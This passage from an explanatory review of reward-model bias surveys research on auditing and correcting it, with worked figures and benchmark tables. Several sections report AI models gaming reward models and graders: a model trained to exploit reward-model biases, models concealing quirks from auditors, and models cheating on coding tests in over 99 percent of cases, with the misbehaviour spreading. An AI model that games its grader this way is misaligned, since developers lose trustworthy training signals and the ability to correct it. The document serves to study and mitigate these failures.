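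These are correlations, and neither set included Anthropic's model. But that model's answers became incoherent when reinforcement learning went on for too long, so it may well have been damaged somewhat before the researchers stopped. If it was, some tools could have performed worse on it than on an undamaged model with the same aim. The documents that spelled out the answer would have made the tools perform better, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

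### Removing the suspected cause

*AuditBench* also contains a quirk that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 investigations for odd behaviour beyond the planted quirks. In 2,240 of them, about 20 percent, the model under investigation finished its answer and then wrote a made-up reply from the user. All but five of these cases came from models with the stronger concealment training.

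That pointed to the data for this training, where the researchers found a bug. In 11.2 percent of the examples on average, the model was trained to write a user's message instead of an assistant's. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of answers flagged for this in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent on a set of test questions. The few remaining cases were false alarms.

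The habit disappeared when the researchers removed its supposed cause, which is more convincing evidence than an active feature or a suspicious document. In the comparable test for Anthropic's model, a copy trained without the synthetic documents exploited the held-out biases only slightly more often than the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Such a test requires the training data, the means to retrain the model and a good idea of what to remove. It also identifies only which data the habit depends on, so it leaves open whether the documents supplied information about reward models or behaviour to copy.

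## Correcting the reward model and the training

Retraining a model without the suspected data can show where a behavior came from, but developers rarely want to discard all the preference pairs used to train a reward model. They can instead add pairs, edit the reward model's internal calculations, or change how the policy trains against it.

### Pairs that put the feature in the worse answer

If a reward model rewards a useless feature because that feature usually appeared in better answers, the model needs training examples where the feature doesn't help. These could be counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that feature and are marked as equally good, or pairs in which the worse answer has the feature.

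Suppose that in each of 1,000 training pairs, only one answer has the feature, and that answer wins in 600 of them. A reward model that uses only this feature will give it the bonus of 0.41 from the earlier example. If the developer adds 200 pairs in which the answer with the feature always loses, that answer wins in 600 of 1,200 pairs and the bonus disappears. If the developer adds 500 such pairs instead, the answer with the feature wins in only 40 percent of all pairs, and the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.41.

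Something similar may have happened with length. Newer reward models penalize padded answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

*RewardExplainer* tests the approach on three reward models. For each bias found in a model, the researchers took 500 ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the biased feature to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They then used GPT-4o again to check that the preferred answer was still better and that only the rejected one had the feature. For RM-Mistral-7B, which had six biases, 775 of about 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length limit.

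The researchers mixed the new pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and trained the reward model further. To check whether extra training alone would help, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives percentage scores on two benchmarks that measure resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
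|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the improvement. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. The Skywork model gained so little from them that the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers report no margins of error for these scores.

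The benefit of targeted pairs is clearest for sycophancy. Ordinary pairs lowered all three models' scores on RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions by 2.4 to 5.2 points. With targeted pairs, two models ended above their original scores and the third lost 2.4 points. On JudgeBench, a test of general judgement, the targeted versions scored between 1.3 points below and 1.7 points above the originals.

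One of RM-Mistral's six biases resembles the unrequested film recommendation. The researchers call it scope broadening, or adding related material beyond the task. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from a model, and the answer also mentions precision and recall. This suggests that at least one real reward model sometimes overrates additions nobody asked for, although it doesn't show the same for film recommendations.

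Another of the six behaviours is giving a precise range of uncertainty to seem more credible. Training a reward model to penalise this could backfire, since reward models already tend to penalise honest doubt. The confidence figures in the rewritten answers have no basis, but a reward model might learn to penalise well-founded figures too.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction requires no retraining. It assumes that a bias corresponds roughly to one direction in the reward model's internal state. To find the direction for length, they ran the model on padded and short versions of the same correct solutions. For each version they recorded the state at the last token, just before the final layer turns it into a score. The average state for padded solutions minus the average for short ones, rescaled to length 1, gives the direction p. The correction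 removes the part of each state h that lies along p:

corrected h = h − α (p · h) p

At α = 1, it removes all of that part. If the final layer simply multiplies the state by a list of weights w and adds up the results, the score changes as follows:

corrected score = score − α (p · h)(w · p)

The correction lowers the scores of padded answers relative to short ones when the reward model favours padding (w · p is positive), and raises them when it penalises padding (w · p is negative). The same procedure can therefore correct both the older DeBERTa model and the newer ones, even though their length biases are opposite.

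Fein and colleagues report that the correction narrowed the gap between short and padded solutions. It also worked on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are much more varied than school mathematics. On that benchmark, the correlation between answer length and the DeBERTa model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

As a useful side effect of the correction for hedging, every model scored the plain version of an answer higher on questions it got right and the hedged version higher on questions it got wrong. The correction for the order of options reduced the differences between positions in three of the five models.

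The method failed for sycophancy because Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. They also consider the preference for particular models' prose too entangled with other signals for one direction to capture.

The corrections reduced accuracy only slightly. The average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with the length correction, and by the same amount with the corrections for length, position and hedging combined. The corrections also passed the researchers' formal test, but it allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The small drop in the average is therefore more reassuring than the test result.

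The right strength, α, varies between models. In the test with confidence labels, α = 1 raised the correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-8B. Setting α to 0.5 left Skywork-V2-8B's correlation unchanged. A developer would need access to the reward model's internal state and labelled examples for choosing α.

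Fein and colleagues also used the length correction to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. For general prompts, they computed a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. The correction improved the quality of the chosen answers, adjusted for length, for four of the five reward models.

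### Switching off features for formatting

A single direction can mix an unwanted feature with something useful. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, instead use sparse autoencoders to find and suppress features that respond to formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text, and then copy each one without it. They compared how strongly each autoencoder feature responded to the two versions and ranked the features by:

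feature score = average difference / (variation in the difference + a small constant)

The researchers selected the ten features with the highest scores. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these features to zero, rebuilds the internal state from the remaining features, and continues the calculation. One formatting feature is active on the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text.

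Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench to test six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On each question, the reward model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. The incorrect answer has better formatting in the hard questions, the correct answer has better formatting in the easy ones, and both have the same formatting in the normal ones. The figures below are averages over the six models.

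| Questions | Original accuracy | With the features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The fall on easy questions is expected, because the corrected reward models can rely less on formatting to find the right answer. The loss of about one point on normal questions better measures the damage to their judgement.

The correction also left most of the effect of presentation in place, since the gap between easy and hard questions shrank only from about 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, because RM-Bench's styles also differ in how detailed the answers are.

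Sun and colleagues argue that the features must be separated first. When they skipped the autoencoder and subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the internal state, overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In an older Skywork model, accuracy dropped from 89 to 21 percent on easy questions and rose from 47 to 82 percent on hard ones, so the model had evidently come to favour plain text.

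This comparison doesn't show whether autoencoders are necessary. The simpler method subtracted the same amount from every answer, formatted or not, at several layers. Fein and colleagues removed only as much of a direction as each answer contained, at a single point, and lost little accuracy. Nobody has compared the two corrections on the same bias.

Sun and colleagues also need an autoencoder already trained for the same base model. Theirs reconstructed the reward models' internal states well only in the first ten layers, which was enough for formatting because most of the relevant features were in layers 1 to 3. A bias that arises in later layers would be harder to correct this way. The features don't transfer cleanly between reward models. Applying features found in the older Skywork model to a reward model called Tulu raised its accuracy on hard questions from 34 to 62 percent but lowered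 its overall accuracy from 66.5 to 60 percent.

### When correcting one bias worsens another

Neither *RewardExplainer* nor *SteerRM* trained a policy against a corrected reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is a serious omission, because a policy can respond to a correction by exploiting a different bias. A benchmark wouldn't reveal this if its answers came from other models.

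In the running example, suppose a reward model overrates both length and formatting, and a developer removes the bonus for length. It is tempting to conclude that the policy will format more, since formatting still pays. Whether it does depends on how the two features are related in the reference model's answers. The paper's proofs use a simple case in which the features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing a length bonus of w then changes the average amount of formatting by:

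change in formatting = −ρ × w / β

Length and formatting are both measured in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them in the reference model's answers. If longer answers tend to have more formatting, ρ is positive and formatting falls along with length. If the two are uncorrelated, formatting stays the same because it earns the same bonus as before. Formatting rises only if ρ is negative. With w = 0.41, β = 0.5 and ρ = −0.3, it rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

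The result is different if the developer trains until the policy has drifted a fixed distance from the reference model, instead of fixing β. Once length no longer earns a bonus, the policy can use more of that distance for formatting. If the two bonuses were equal and the features unrelated, the policy's increase in formatting over the reference model becomes about 41 percent larger. With ρ = 0.5, it becomes about 15 percent larger. These figures follow from the same simple case, although the paper doesn't work them out.

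The paper's own training runs show a similar effect with confidence instead of formatting. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against Skywork-V2-8B and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
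| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty had worked. The rise in confidence makes sense, because hedges add length. At λ = 8, leaving out a ten-token hedge raises the score by 0.8 points.

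These runs are good evidence that a length penalty can do harm elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about carefully fitted corrections, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of matching it to Skywork-V2-8B's measured length bias. A strong enough penalty would shorten answers and remove hedges even if the reward model had no bias. The penalty may also have lowered trivia accuracy directly, by leaving the policy less room to work out an answer.

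In the training runs, the length penalty didn't significantly change the policy's tendency to give in to users. An increase was a second feared side effect, because a length penalty might favour replies that endorse what the user did. Among 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the researchers found that those endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

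The researchers also tested a correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve to the relation between length and score and subtracts it. They applied it to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. Over a whole set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. When the researchers used the corrected scores to choose among several answers, quality on general prompts improved for two reward models and declined for two. On mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate.

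The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such failures, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof describes four reference models used with the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so the benchmark results are identical. Removing the length bonus improves the trained policy with one reference model, whose longer answers tend to be worse, but harms it with another, whose longer answers tend to be better.

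This proof shows that failures can happen, but not how common they are. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published corrections. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting, twelve improved it but were published without enough information about other biases, and thirteen were never tested for their effect on the quality of a policy's answers. The paper recommends testing a correction with at least two reference models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. Such a test can still miss a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

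### Changing the policy's training

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and limit how far the policy exploits it, most simply by raising β. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the useless feature's final rate from 38 to 2 percent. But a useful feature that earns a bonus of 1 and starts in 10 percent of answers would then end up in 45 percent of them instead of almost all.

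A stronger penalty doesn't always prevent exploitation, either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 analysis by Kwa and colleagues of reward models with heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but still common enough for a policy to exploit. The policy can then reach a very high score with little drift and no gain in quality. The paper also cites Laidlaw and colleagues, who proved a guarantee for a penalty that measures drift differently.

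Another option is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the policy trains on their average or lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes. For example, averaging a reward model that favours padding with one that penalises it could cancel much of the bias. But all five of Fein and colleagues' reward models penalised hedging, so their average score would too.

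Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2024). Ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. They worked better when the members came from separately pretrained language models than when the members differed only in later training, which fits the finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. Ensembles require running several reward models for every answer, and, as Fein and colleagues point out, they can't remove one specific unwanted feature.

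Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else a model learns from exploiting its grader, even if the exploitation continues. During training, the model is given instructions that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on their models that cheated on coding tests. A one-line change to the instructions reduced the spread of misbehaviour to other situations by 75 to 90 percent, although the models still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases.

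The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns to see itself as working against them, while permitted cheating does not teach it this. The result is strong evidence that how training frames an exploit can affect how far its consequences spread. But the grader was a program that ran tests, so the same line may not work as well with a learned reward model.

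The method might work on an ordinary quirk by tying the habit to the instruction. A policy told during training that its grader likes film recommendations could learn to add them only when that instruction is present. But the developer would have to know about the error in advance, and could then try to correct it directly. Permission to please the grader might also strengthen a general aim of pleasing it. These are inferences from the coding experiment, which didn't test either possibility.

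### When the policy still believes in the error

These remedies don't directly address a policy that acts on its beliefs about reward models. Suppose a policy learned from published research that a real reward model overrated film recommendations, and began to exploit the error. If the developer then corrected the reward model, the policy's belief would be out of date, but the correction alone wouldn't change that belief.

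Further training won't necessarily remove the habit of recommending films. If the developer continues from the same policy, that policy becomes the new reference model. If the corrected reward model gives film recommendations a bonus of exactly zero, the odds formula multiplies their odds by exp(0), or 1, so they stay as common as before. The corrected reward model would have to penalise them to make them rarer.

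The same is true of a habit that a policy has drifted into, but in that case the developer can return to the original reference model and train again with the corrected scores. This may not work if the reference model already acts on information about graders from its training data. Even a reward model that penalised film recommendations might suppress them only on prompts like those used in training, and the policy might still exploit other supposed errors. These are inferences, because no known experiment has corrected an error in a real reward model and then checked whether a policy that had learned about the error kept the habit.

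In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't start exploiting the biases just from reading about them, which is some reason to think the problem would be limited. So knowledge of an error may be harmless in a model with no tendency to exploit it.

For a model that does have this tendency, changing its beliefs may work better than changing the reward model. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise once it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. Documents saying that reward models no longer favour film recommendations might stop a policy from adding them. But the policy would still aim for its grader's approval, and could start exploiting the next error it read about.
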